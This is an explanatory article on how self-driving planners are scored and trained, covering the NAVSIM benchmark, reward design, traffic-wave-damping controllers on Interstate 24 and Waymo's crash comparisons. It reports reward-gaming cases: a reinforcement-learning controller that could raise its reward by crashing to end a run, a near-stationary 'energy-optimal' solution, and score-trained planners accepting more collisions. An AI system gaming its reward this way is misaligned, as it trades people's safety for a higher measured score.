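Researchers who train driving programs with different rewards need a common test to compare them. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a popular benchmark for programs that plan a path from camera images, and the benchmark's first competition drew 143 teams. It scores each planned path between 0 and 1. Developers now also train programs to raise that score.

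### How the benchmark scores a path

The test set has about 12,000 moments from recorded drives in real traffic. At each one, the program receives sensor images, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It then plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path on a flat map while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program cannot revise its plan during the simulation.

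The simulator calculates five subscores, each between 0 and 1:

- *No at-fault collision* (NC) is 0 if the car hits another road user through its own fault, and ½ if it hits a static object.
- *Drivable area* (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- *Time to collision* (TTC) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming that it holds its speed and direction.
- *Progress* (EP) is the distance covered as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover.
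- *Comfort* (C) depends on whether acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, stay within limits.

The score for the scene, called the PDM score, is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) ÷ 12

The benchmark averages this score over all scenes, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from the reference planner and an earlier planning competition, not from a regulator or a survey. The top three entries in the 2024 competition would have finished in the same order with equal weights, which suggests that the ranking is robust but doesn't show that the weights match anyone's priorities.

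Most recorded driving is easy. A program that keeps the car's speed and direction constant scores 79 on the full data set, so the researchers removed the scenes where it scored above 80. It scores 21 on the test scenes that remain. They also removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80, partly to get rid of labelling errors.

### A near-miss against standing still

Suppose a car drives smoothly and covers the full distance, but gets so close to the car in front that it fails on time to collision. Its score is (0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 0.58. A second car stays where it is while the traffic ahead moves off. It scores (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 12, which is also 0.58. (A car waiting in a queue is safe from this penalty, because the benchmark discards low progress scores when the reference planner could cover less than 5 metres.)

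A careful driver would rarely consider these equal. Standing still for four seconds at a green light annoys the people behind, but the near-miss could have injured someone. On a motorway the stop might be worse, because a stationary car is a hazard there. Participants in the British workshops said that a careful and competent driver leaves space, which suggests they would mark the near-miss down, though nobody asked them to compare the two.

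Hitting a road user reduces a scene's score to zero, but averaging over scenes lets progress outweigh a small risk of a crash. A cautious path that covers 90 per cent of the reference distance scores 0.958. A bolder path that covers all of it scores 1 if nothing goes wrong, so it does better on average as long as its risk of a collision is below 4.2 per cent, or one collision in 24 scenes (about a minute and a half of driving). If the risk is of a near-miss instead, the threshold is 10 per cent.

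The score can also penalise drivers for anticipating hazards. Suppose a driver slows from 40 to 26 km/h beside parked vans in case a child steps out, though in nearly every recording no child does. If the reference planner would have stayed at 40 km/h, slowing down cuts progress to 0.65 and the score to 0.85.

### What version 2 added

Version 1 did not penalise running a red light unless it led to some other failure. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added traffic-light compliance and driving direction to the factors that can reduce a score to zero. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), a car fails on traffic-light compliance if it crosses a stop line at a red light. For driving direction, it can travel up to 2 metres the wrong way without penalty, gets half marks between 2 and 6 metres, and gets zero beyond that.

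In the weighted average, time to collision and progress still have a weight of 5 each, while lane keeping and two comfort measures have a weight of 2 each. The near-miss and the stationary car therefore still tie at 11/16.

Version 2 ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. A car can then cross into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle without penalty, as the human did. But the car is also excused when the human drove badly, a risk that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Britain's draft principles would use only law-abiding, attentive drivers for such a comparison.

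The new version also tests recovery from small errors. After planning from the real images, the program plans again from synthetic images that show the scene from nearby positions four seconds later. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by a weighted average of the later plans' scores, with the most weight on positions closest to where the first plan ended. Other vehicles now react to the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths.

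One planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on synthetic images of the same views, and 44.2 on synthetic images from the new positions. Using synthetic images therefore lowered its score only slightly, but it drove much worse from positions that a human driver had not reached.

### RefineDrive and training on the score

The winner of the 2024 competition had already trained its program to predict the subscores of many possible paths so it could choose a good one. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the PDM score both to build its training reward and to judge the result, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner on the score's components. The benchmark has separate scenes for training and testing, so these programs don't learn the answers. But they are trained and tested on nearly the same criteria, and neither the training nor the testing covers what the score leaves out.

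*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the score with training on a stricter reward. The researchers started with a model that had learned to produce a path from images and text by imitating human drivers. They ran it on the training scenes and collected the paths that hit something or left the road. The simulator diagnosed each failure, including details such as when a collision happened and with what. The researchers then searched a bank of human paths for one that was similar to the failed path but safe in the same scene, and trained the model to produce the diagnosis and this corrected path.

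The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the reward for each path was

2F + (1 − F/2) × S + F × P/4

F, the hard-safety condition, is 1 if the path has no at-fault collision, stays within the drivable area and passes the time-to-collision check, and 0 otherwise. S is a graded safety score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the car keeps further from obstacles and the road edge, and when any violation comes later. P is progress.

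An unsafe path scores S, which is at most 1, while a safe path scores between 2 and 2.75. Progress counts only for safe paths. This breaks the tie in the earlier example, since the near-miss scores at most 1 and the stationary car at least 2. Unsafe paths also get graded scores, so the model can learn which failures are worse even in scenes where every path it tries is unsafe.

The table compares three versions of the model after the correction stage. Higher is better in every column.

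| Reinforcement learning | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Rewarded with the PDM score | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Rewarded for safety first | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training on the PDM score raised it by 2.5 points but made collisions and near-misses more common. The collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2, equivalent to about 60 more test scenes with a collision. The total still rose because the vehicle made more progress and left the road less often. The safety-first reward gave the same progress without the extra collisions.

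Without the correction stage, however, that reward produced a model that scored 97.8 on collisions, below the original imitator's 98.6. In another variant, Sun and colleagues used the recorded driver's path as the correction instead of the most similar safe one. Its overall score of 91.6 was almost the same as the full system's, but its collision score was 98.1, which meant nearly 50% more collisions than the full system, a difference that the overall scores don't show.

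Some of these differences could be chance, because the results give a single figure for each variant. *NAVSIM* found a standard deviation of 0.56 points across otherwise identical training runs of an older planner, though *CLOVER* (2026) found almost no variation between three runs of a newer one.

The reward's strict ranking also applies only when the outcome of each path is known, and a model often can't determine from a camera image whether a path is safe. If S is 0.6 either way, covering the full distance instead of 90 per cent of it raises the expected reward as long as the risk of an unsafe result is below 1.3 per cent. This limit is much stricter than the 10 per cent that the PDM score allows for a near-miss, but the reward still trades some safety for progress.

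Sun and colleagues also tested the model on version 2's extra measures, which the reward didn't include. It had the second-lowest results of seven planners for driving direction (98.1) and lane keeping (94.4). Sun and colleagues give no figures for the model before this training, so the reward may not have caused the low results.

### Scores above the human driver's

RefineDrive is no longer near the top. The planner DrivoR, described in *Driving on Registers* (2026), reached 94.6 with added simulated data, and *CLOVER* reached 94.5. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at the company Applied Intuition, has the highest reported score so far, 95.5. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8.

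| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds speed and direction | 68.0 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 100 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| TransFuser (2024 baseline) | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 100 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Rule-based reference planner | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |
| RefineDrive | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 100 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
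| DrivoR, with simulated data | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Nearly all the points the human drivers lost were for progress, because they covered less distance than the reference planner could. That planner does worse on collisions than any of the learned planners in the table, even though it is given the exact positions of other road users.

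The drivers' perfect safety scores are also partly a result of how the researchers chose the scenes. They removed every scene where the driver scored below 80, which excluded all near-misses and collisions, because a near-miss limits the score to 58 and a collision limits it to 50 or less. On the unfiltered recordings, human drivers score 91.

DrivoR collides more than the human driver but almost matches the human total because it drives further. The test covers about 13.5 hours of driving, and DrivoR's collision score is equivalent to about 110 collisions in that time, or one every seven minutes. Xiong and colleagues put the American rate at about one every 16,000 hours. The test exaggerates the difference because its scenes are unusually difficult and the car can't replan, but a planner can still equal the human score without being nearly as safe.

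Xiong and colleagues trained a camera-based planner without copying human driving. They first trained a program by self-play, in which it controlled every vehicle in a simple simulator, and then trained the planner to match it. The program's reward covered collisions, comfort, traffic rules and reaching a goal. The researchers drew random weights for these terms for each car and gave them to the program as input, so it learned a range of driving styles.

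The program drove more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours. At a human-level rate of one crash per 800,000 km, it would crash about 3,000 times over that distance. Self-play could therefore be used to measure a crash rate that low, which ordinary training runs are too short to detect. Crashes in the simulator could still differ from real ones in number and cause.

On navhard, version 2's difficult test, the same planner scored 59.4, the highest result reported, compared with 56.6 for the rule-based planner. Version 2 scores need careful interpretation because *DriveFuture* (2026) reports that researchers have used two versions of the scoring code, from before and after a correction. Some researchers, including Sun and colleagues, also apply the new formula to the old test scenes and skip the recovery stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage.

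### Whether the score predicts driving

NAVSIM version 1 is an open-loop test: the program plans once and never responds to the results of its own driving. In a closed-loop test, the car moves, receives new sensor data and plans again, so small errors can build up. Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of test using 83 planners. A single-stage score like version 1's explained about 70 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, and the two-stage score explained 80 per cent. They do not claim that either score predicts performance on real roads.

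*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop ranking, while the collision score had a correlation of only 0.45. That low figure could easily be chance, because there were so few planners and all of them scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions.

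A planner called SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive behind these figures leaves slow driving out of the main score. In addition, two of the planners that overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive had made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM.

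A program can score highly without detecting the traffic around it. *Driving on Memory* (2026) removed the camera images from DrivoR and gave it the car's own motion and stored information about the fixed surroundings. This planner scored 91.1, just below RefineDrive. It drove more slowly where traffic was likely to be dense, and lost points mainly on progress. On a real road, it would not brake for a child because it could not detect one.

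The assumption that other road users don't react can make the score too low or too high. If a car merges into a gap that a considerate driver would have widened, the recorded driver doesn't slow down and the simulator may register a crash. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry and the lorry hits it from behind, version 1 generally doesn't count the collision as the car's fault.

Researchers can also raise a score by choosing which version of a program to report. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that NAVSIM version 1 has no standard set of scenes for making that choice, so developers have to set aside some training scenes. For its NAVSIM version 2 results, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* reports the best evaluation within each training run, separately for each test, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck on those scenes.

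### Scores based on human ratings

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, brings people's judgement into the score more directly. According to *SimWAM* (2026), each test scene has three reference paths that human raters scored from 0 to 10, and the benchmark compares the program's path with them. Raters could give 2 to a near-miss and 5 to a stationary car, so nobody would need to choose weights for progress and time to collision. They could also reward slowing beside parked vans, even though no child appears in the recording.

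The raters score only the reference paths, so a good path that resembles none of the three may score badly. The scale is also short, so a single fatal crash barely lowers the average. A planner that earns 8 in 99 scenes and 0 for a fatal crash in the hundredth averages 7.92, which is higher than a planner that earns a steady 7.9 and never crashes. The score also reflects the raters' idea of good driving, which may differ from that of cyclists or pedestrians.

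### Searching for the failures behind an average

A driving program could score well on average and still fail every time it meets one rare situation, such as an oncoming car partly hidden by a bus. Failure search deliberately looks for such situations. In one early method, adaptive stress testing, a second program uses reinforcement learning to find changes to the traffic that make the driving program fail, favouring failures that are likely to happen. More recent methods use language models to write the scenes.

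Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that looking only for crashes isn't enough, because identical crashes can have different causes. One driving program may detect an oncoming car too late, while another detects it but steers erratically. As a program drives in simulation, their system estimates which parts of the image influenced each decision, how uncertain the program was and how abruptly its commands changed. If 40 per cent of the influence came from the sky and buildings, for example, the system records a mismatch of 0.4.

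A model that processes images and text then uses this evidence to diagnose the weakness, and a language model designs new scenes to expose it. If a program reacts late to oncoming cars, the new scenes require it to recognize the cars early and steer decisively. The developer retrains the program on these scenes and repeats the process. According to Do and colleagues, this method made several driving programs more robust than other ways of generating scenes did. The diagnosis could still be wrong, because estimates of what influenced a neural network are uncertain.

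Do and colleagues warn that in failure search, too, a generator rewarded only for causing failures may earn its reward by using faults in the simulator or repeating the same kind of crash. Even a realistic set of failures doesn't give a crash rate, because the search makes rare situations common. An assessor could use the failures to find gaps in a safety case, but would need other evidence of how often those situations occur on real roads.

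## Automated cars that damp traffic waves

NAVSIM and similar benchmarks score how one car drives, but not how it affects the traffic behind it, where a small slowdown can grow from car to car until a car has to stop. Researchers have tested whether a few automated cars can prevent this, and whether cars already on sale make it worse.

### Jams on an empty ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres round, with no junctions or narrow points. Sugiyama and colleagues had already shown that jams can form on such a track. Stern and Cui's team told drivers to follow the car ahead safely and to catch up if a gap opened. In the first run, a stop-and-go wave appeared after 79 seconds.

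A program could control one car's speed, though a person always steered. In the first run, a program called FollowerStopper controlled the speed. It holds a set speed when the gap ahead is safe and slows down when it isn't. The gap grows when the car in front speeds away and shrinks when that car reaches the next slowdown. The controlled car can often get through the slowdown without braking, so the drivers behind have less to react to. In the second run, a trained human driver did this instead of a program. In the third, a program aimed for the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about the time it took to drive one lap.

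The table compares the period after the wave appeared with the best period under control.

| Who controlled the car's speed | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Heavy braking (per vehicle per km) | Flow (vehicles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
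| Averaging program | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

FollowerStopper worked best at 7.5 metres per second, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. When the researchers raised the setting to 8, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and having to slow down, and the wave returned. On a motorway nobody knows the right speed in advance. The averaging program doesn't need that speed to be set, but traffic flow fell by 2.5 per cent when it was used.

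The controller probably didn't cause all of the 14 per cent rise in flow in the first run. Flow was highest, at 2,133 vehicles an hour, after the human driver took back control, even though the wave reappeared in that period. Drivers also couldn't overtake on the ring, so nobody could move into the gap the controlled car left.

### The condition for string stability

A simple follower shows why waves grow. Suppose a car accelerates at

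k_p × (gap − standstill gap − hv) + k_v × (u − v)

where v is its own speed, u is the speed of the car ahead and h is the time gap it tries to keep. The gain k_p determines how strongly it corrects an error in the gap, and k_v how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used this model, with a sensor delay added, to describe cars on the market.

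The gap changes at the rate u − v, so differentiating the formula leaves an equation that contains only the two speeds. Now suppose that the speed of the car ahead rises and falls slightly at a frequency of ω radians per second. If G is the follower's swing in speed divided by the leader's, then

G² = (k_p² + k_v²ω²) ÷ ((k_p − ω²)² + (k_v + hk_p)²ω²)

String stability requires G to be no more than 1 at any frequency, so the denominator must be at least as large as the numerator. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms common to both and dividing by ω² gives

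ω² + k_p(h²k_p + 2hk_v − 2) ≥ 0

Slow waves are the hardest to damp, because ω² is then close to zero. The condition holds at every frequency only if

h²k_p + 2hk_v ≥ 2

With k_p at 0.2 and k_v at 0.5, the time gap must be at least about 1.53 seconds to keep speed swings from growing as they pass from car to car. At a gap of 1 second, a swing that repeats every 24 seconds grows by about 6 per cent per car, so a 2 km/h swing becomes 6.4 km/h after twenty cars. At 1.8 seconds, the same swing shrinks by about 8 per cent per car and is below 0.4 km/h after twenty cars.

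As with the safe-distance rule, longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane carries. At 25 m/s, increasing the gap from 1 second to 1.8 seconds cuts that number by nearly 40 per cent. A developer could instead raise k_v to 0.9, which would make the 1-second gap stable if the sensors had no delay, but passengers would then feel the car respond to every small change of speed ahead.

### Cruise control already on sale

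Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows down to keep a chosen gap behind the car in front. Gunter and colleagues tested it on seven 2018 cars from two makes, recording more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted a mathematical model of car-following to each car's data and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap settings, meaning that a change in speed can grow as it passes back through a line of such cars.

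With their fitted values, h²k_p + 2hk_v is between 0.30 and 0.89, but it needs to reach 2 even when the delay is ignored. One car left a gap of 2.05 seconds at its longest setting, but it responded so weakly that it would have needed a gap of about 5 seconds.

They also drove seven cars of one model in a line behind a lead car, all on the shortest gap setting. The lead car slowed from 80 to 71 km/h. This slowdown of about 10 km/h grew to 40 km/h by the end of the line, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. The last car dropped below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so its driver had to take over.

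Human drivers also amplify disturbances, and the researchers didn't compare them with these systems, so the systems could still be an improvement. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2015 electric car was also string unstable, although a moderately long line of them could damp some disturbances. Newer systems may behave differently.

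### Training a controller for Interstate 24

If only about one car in twenty is automated, it has to offset the amplification by the human drivers behind it. Suppose each of twenty human drivers amplifies a swing by 6 per cent, as in the example with 1-second gaps. The swing more than triples along the line, so the automated car must first cut it to less than a third of its size. With the simple formula and the same gains, that would take a time gap of about 12 seconds.

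In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of university researchers, carmakers and the Tennessee transport department put 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour near Nashville. According to Temple University (2023), about 300 cameras tracked every vehicle on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24. The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

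The fleet used several control programs. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe the main one, which ran on Nissan Rogues, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. They trained it in a one-lane simulator where the first car repeated a recorded drive on Interstate 24. The automated car came next, followed by 24 simulated human drivers whose settings made them amplify waves. They also modeled lane changes to check how the program handled cars cutting in.

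They revised the reward several times.

| Version | What reduced the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own fuel use and acceleration | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | The same, plus gaps outside set limits | Still crashes and large gaps; most controllers worsened fuel economy |
| 3 | As version 2, but with the fuel use of all 25 cars | No crashes, but the car kept the longest gap allowed |
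| 4 | As version 3, plus a small penalty for larger gaps | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy of the whole line up 23% |
| 5 (used on the road) | Acceleration, departure from a target speed, fuel use of the line, gaps outside the limits | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy of the whole line up 23% |

In version 1 every step brought a penalty, so the car could improve its total by crashing and ending the run. Later versions added a point per step. The final reward was

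1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃ × average fuel use − c₄ × (1 if the gap is outside the limits)

where a is the car's acceleration and v* is a target speed from a central server, which used traffic data about three minutes old. Nothing in it measures the wave. The researchers relied on fuel use instead, because repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. But a stationary car uses very little, and Jang and colleagues describe coming to a stop as the "degenerate energy-optimal solution" that the gap limits are there to prevent.

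The final candidates still had a milder form of the same problem. In free-flowing traffic, a controller designed for congestion cut fuel use per mile by 25 to 29 per cent, but only by slowing traffic from 116 km/h to between 76 and 84 km/h. The researchers therefore used it only below 60 mph (97 km/h) and trained another for higher speeds. In simulation, with 4 per cent of cars automated, the combination cut fuel use by about 3 per cent at a bottleneck and by 17 to 23 per cent in a stop-and-go wave, but did not reduce it in free flow. Those results are based on only a few recorded drives.

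### The layers around it

The learned program chose a maximum speed and one of three gap settings, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, for the Nissan's own adaptive cruise control, which followed the car ahead and did the braking. As with train protection on a metro, the safety argument could rest mainly on the ordinary cruise control. The program didn't receive the distance to the car ahead, which made it usable on more types of vehicle.

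The speed setting also had to stay between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second.

On the Monday of the test week, the researchers tested the learned controller on five cars and found that the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was fully stopped. The setting is only a maximum, so the cruise control should still have kept the car behind the one in front.

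Other faults affected reliability. The controller worked only when the car was heading west, and noise in the satellite positions could make a stationary car appear not to be. The server that sent target speeds was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. A car with these faults is no more dangerous than an ordinary Nissan, but it may do little to damp traffic waves.

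### What the cameras recorded

Nobody knows how traffic would have flowed that week without the automated cars. The fleet stayed off the road on Tuesday because of bad weather, which makes that day a poor comparison. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles close behind an automated car with vehicles further back. In slow traffic on Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29 per cent lower within 300 metres behind an automated car than 300 to 600 metres behind. Estimated fuel consumption was also lower for the closer vehicles.

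These results are consistent with the cars damping waves, but they have other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind an automated car also drove more slowly on average, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it drives no more smoothly. Dense traffic puts more vehicles within the first 300 metres, so the two groups may have been in different conditions. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give no figure for the fuel saved on the road as a whole.

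*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner comparison, though for a single car. The car, a Toyota, used a hand-designed controller that combined a safe-distance rule, a target speed and a forecast of what the car ahead would do. Each part calculated an acceleration, and the car applied the lowest. Over the 1.4 km behind the Toyota, the variance of speed was half that of the traffic in front, so the typical swing in speed was about 30 per cent smaller. The front sensor lost its signal several times, which could have made the controller greatly overestimate the gap to the car ahead.

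Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the Toyota. If cars in dense traffic are 25 metres apart, there are 24 of them in 600 metres, so a continuous effect would require about one car in 24, or 4 per cent, to be automated in every lane. The researchers had expected automated cars to make up only 1 to 3 per cent of traffic on the day.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories, recorded over 40 days on the same road, to estimate emissions if each vehicle had driven more smoothly without ever leaving a gap of more than 0.1 mile (160 metres). In this estimate, carbon dioxide fell by 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29 to 36 per cent, but no fleet has yet achieved these savings.

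### Putting stability into training

A developer can add a penalty for amplification to the reward. For example, training could subtract

w × max(0, swing behind ÷ swing ahead − 1)

which is zero as long as the car passes back a smaller swing than it receives. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) built wave damping into the objective of a controller trained on recorded driving, and called it a form of altruism. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) also rewards a car for damping oscillations, and varies its mass, engine response and tyre grip, since a controller that damps waves in an empty car may not do so in a loaded one. As with any weighted reward, training can still accept some amplification in return for a gain elsewhere.

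Another option is to restrict the controller so that it can't learn an unstable response. The network could choose h and k_p for the simple follower, while a fixed formula raises k_v until h²k_p + 2hk_v reaches 2. With h at 1.2 and k_p at 0.2, k_v would have to be at least 0.71. The derivation assumes fixed gains and no delay, so a network that keeps changing its gains, on a car with slow sensors, could still amplify a wave.

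Developers can also test for stability after training instead of training for it. An evaluator makes a simulated lead car speed up and slow down at many frequencies and measures how much the follower's speed swings. The test has to cover both small and large swings, because a neural network that damps a 2 km/h swing may amplify a 20 km/h one. The CIRCLES researchers trained their controller on fuel use and then checked for damping. In a simulated line of 200 vehicles whose leader replayed a recorded drive, an earlier version of the controller reduced the spread of speeds at each successive automated car.

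### What drivers will put up with

A car that drives at a steady speed through a traffic wave needs enough room in front of it for the gap to grow and shrink as the car ahead speeds up and slows down. If the speed of the car ahead swings by 5 m/s either side of the average once a minute, the gap changes by about 95 metres. If each full swing takes two minutes, the gap changes by 190 metres, which is more than the 160-metre cap in the emissions study.

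Each time another driver cuts into a gap like that, the automated car drops back, which slows the people behind it and can start a new disturbance. Its passengers watch other cars pull in ahead while their car appears to be holding up traffic.

The CIRCLES researchers limited gaps partly to keep them "socially-acceptable", and restricted sudden changes in the speed setting after feedback from drivers. Those drivers had volunteered for an experiment and attended a training session, so ordinary owners might be less patient. The researchers chose the gap limits without surveying what drivers or passengers would accept.

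Choosing the shortest gap setting reduces cut-ins for the car's owner but makes waves larger for the drivers behind. In simulations by Gunter and colleagues, disturbances grew faster at the shortest setting than at the longest for almost every car.

Safety rules don't necessarily prevent automated cars from amplifying traffic waves. Under Britain's draft principles, a vehicle should drive smoothly and stably, but a car can brake gently and still slow down by more than the car ahead did. A minimum following distance doesn't guarantee damping either, because a car that responds weakly can amplify waves even at a 2-second gap.

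A regulator could measure directly how much a car amplifies a slowdown, using two cars on a test track. The lead car would slow by 10 km/h, and the following car would pass the test if it slowed by no more than that. But a manufacturer could meet the requirement by setting a following gap so long that owners switch the system off.

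## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the only driverless fleet with enough published mileage for a serious test of whether such cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. It estimates that human drivers would have been in more than five times as many injury crashes over the same distance on similar streets.

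### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo's researchers first compared its crash rates with those of human drivers at 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80 per cent lower and its rate of police-reported crashes 55 per cent lower. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues then studied 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

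Waymo has kept updating these figures with the same methods, and the table shows them as of the end of June 2026. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at human rates | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
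| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious injuries at 170 million miles and a 94 per cent reduction at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the software improved, because both percentages are consistent with the same three crashes, with no new one in the latest 100 million miles.

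The reduction varies a great deal with the type of crash. These are the main types in which someone was hurt:

| Crash type | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
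| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The Waymo is usually the car in front, and although it can keep its distance from the car ahead, it has little control over the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined official crash reports covering about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes serious enough to report to the police, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice.

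### How the human benchmark is built

A standing order requires American companies to report crashes involving an ADS to NHTSA. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites 797 crashes that Waymo reported over six months. But in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

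People rarely report bumps like these. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property, or of 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Comparing counts of all collisions would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are harder to overlook, and Waymo (2025) narrowed its public page further to the most severe outcomes. A company could choose its measures this way to make itself look better, but Waymo still publishes data on the minor collisions as a download.

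For injury crashes, the benchmark corrects for the 32 per cent missing from police reports. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 raises it by nearly half, to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82 per cent lower. Without the correction, it would still be 74 per cent lower. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction, so they probably understate how often human drivers have these crashes.

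Waymo then matches the roads. It takes crash and mileage records for the areas where it operates and leaves out motorways, where its driverless cars have covered few miles. It also divides each area into small cells and weights them by its own driving:

benchmark = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving there, the human benchmark adjusted for location is 5.2. The adjustment is fair because the centre is more dangerous, but it nearly doubles the benchmark and so increases the number of crashes Waymo is credited with avoiding.

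The published reduction in Waymo's injury rate depends on the human benchmark for each city as well as on Waymo's own record. Waymo's rate is slightly higher in San Francisco, at 0.67 per million miles, than in Phoenix, at 0.56. Yet the published reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, because the human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix.

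The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because each Waymo in a collision counts once. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate as the benchmark makes a driverless fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

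Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list uninvolved vehicles either. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash appears in neither count.

### Two checks from insurers

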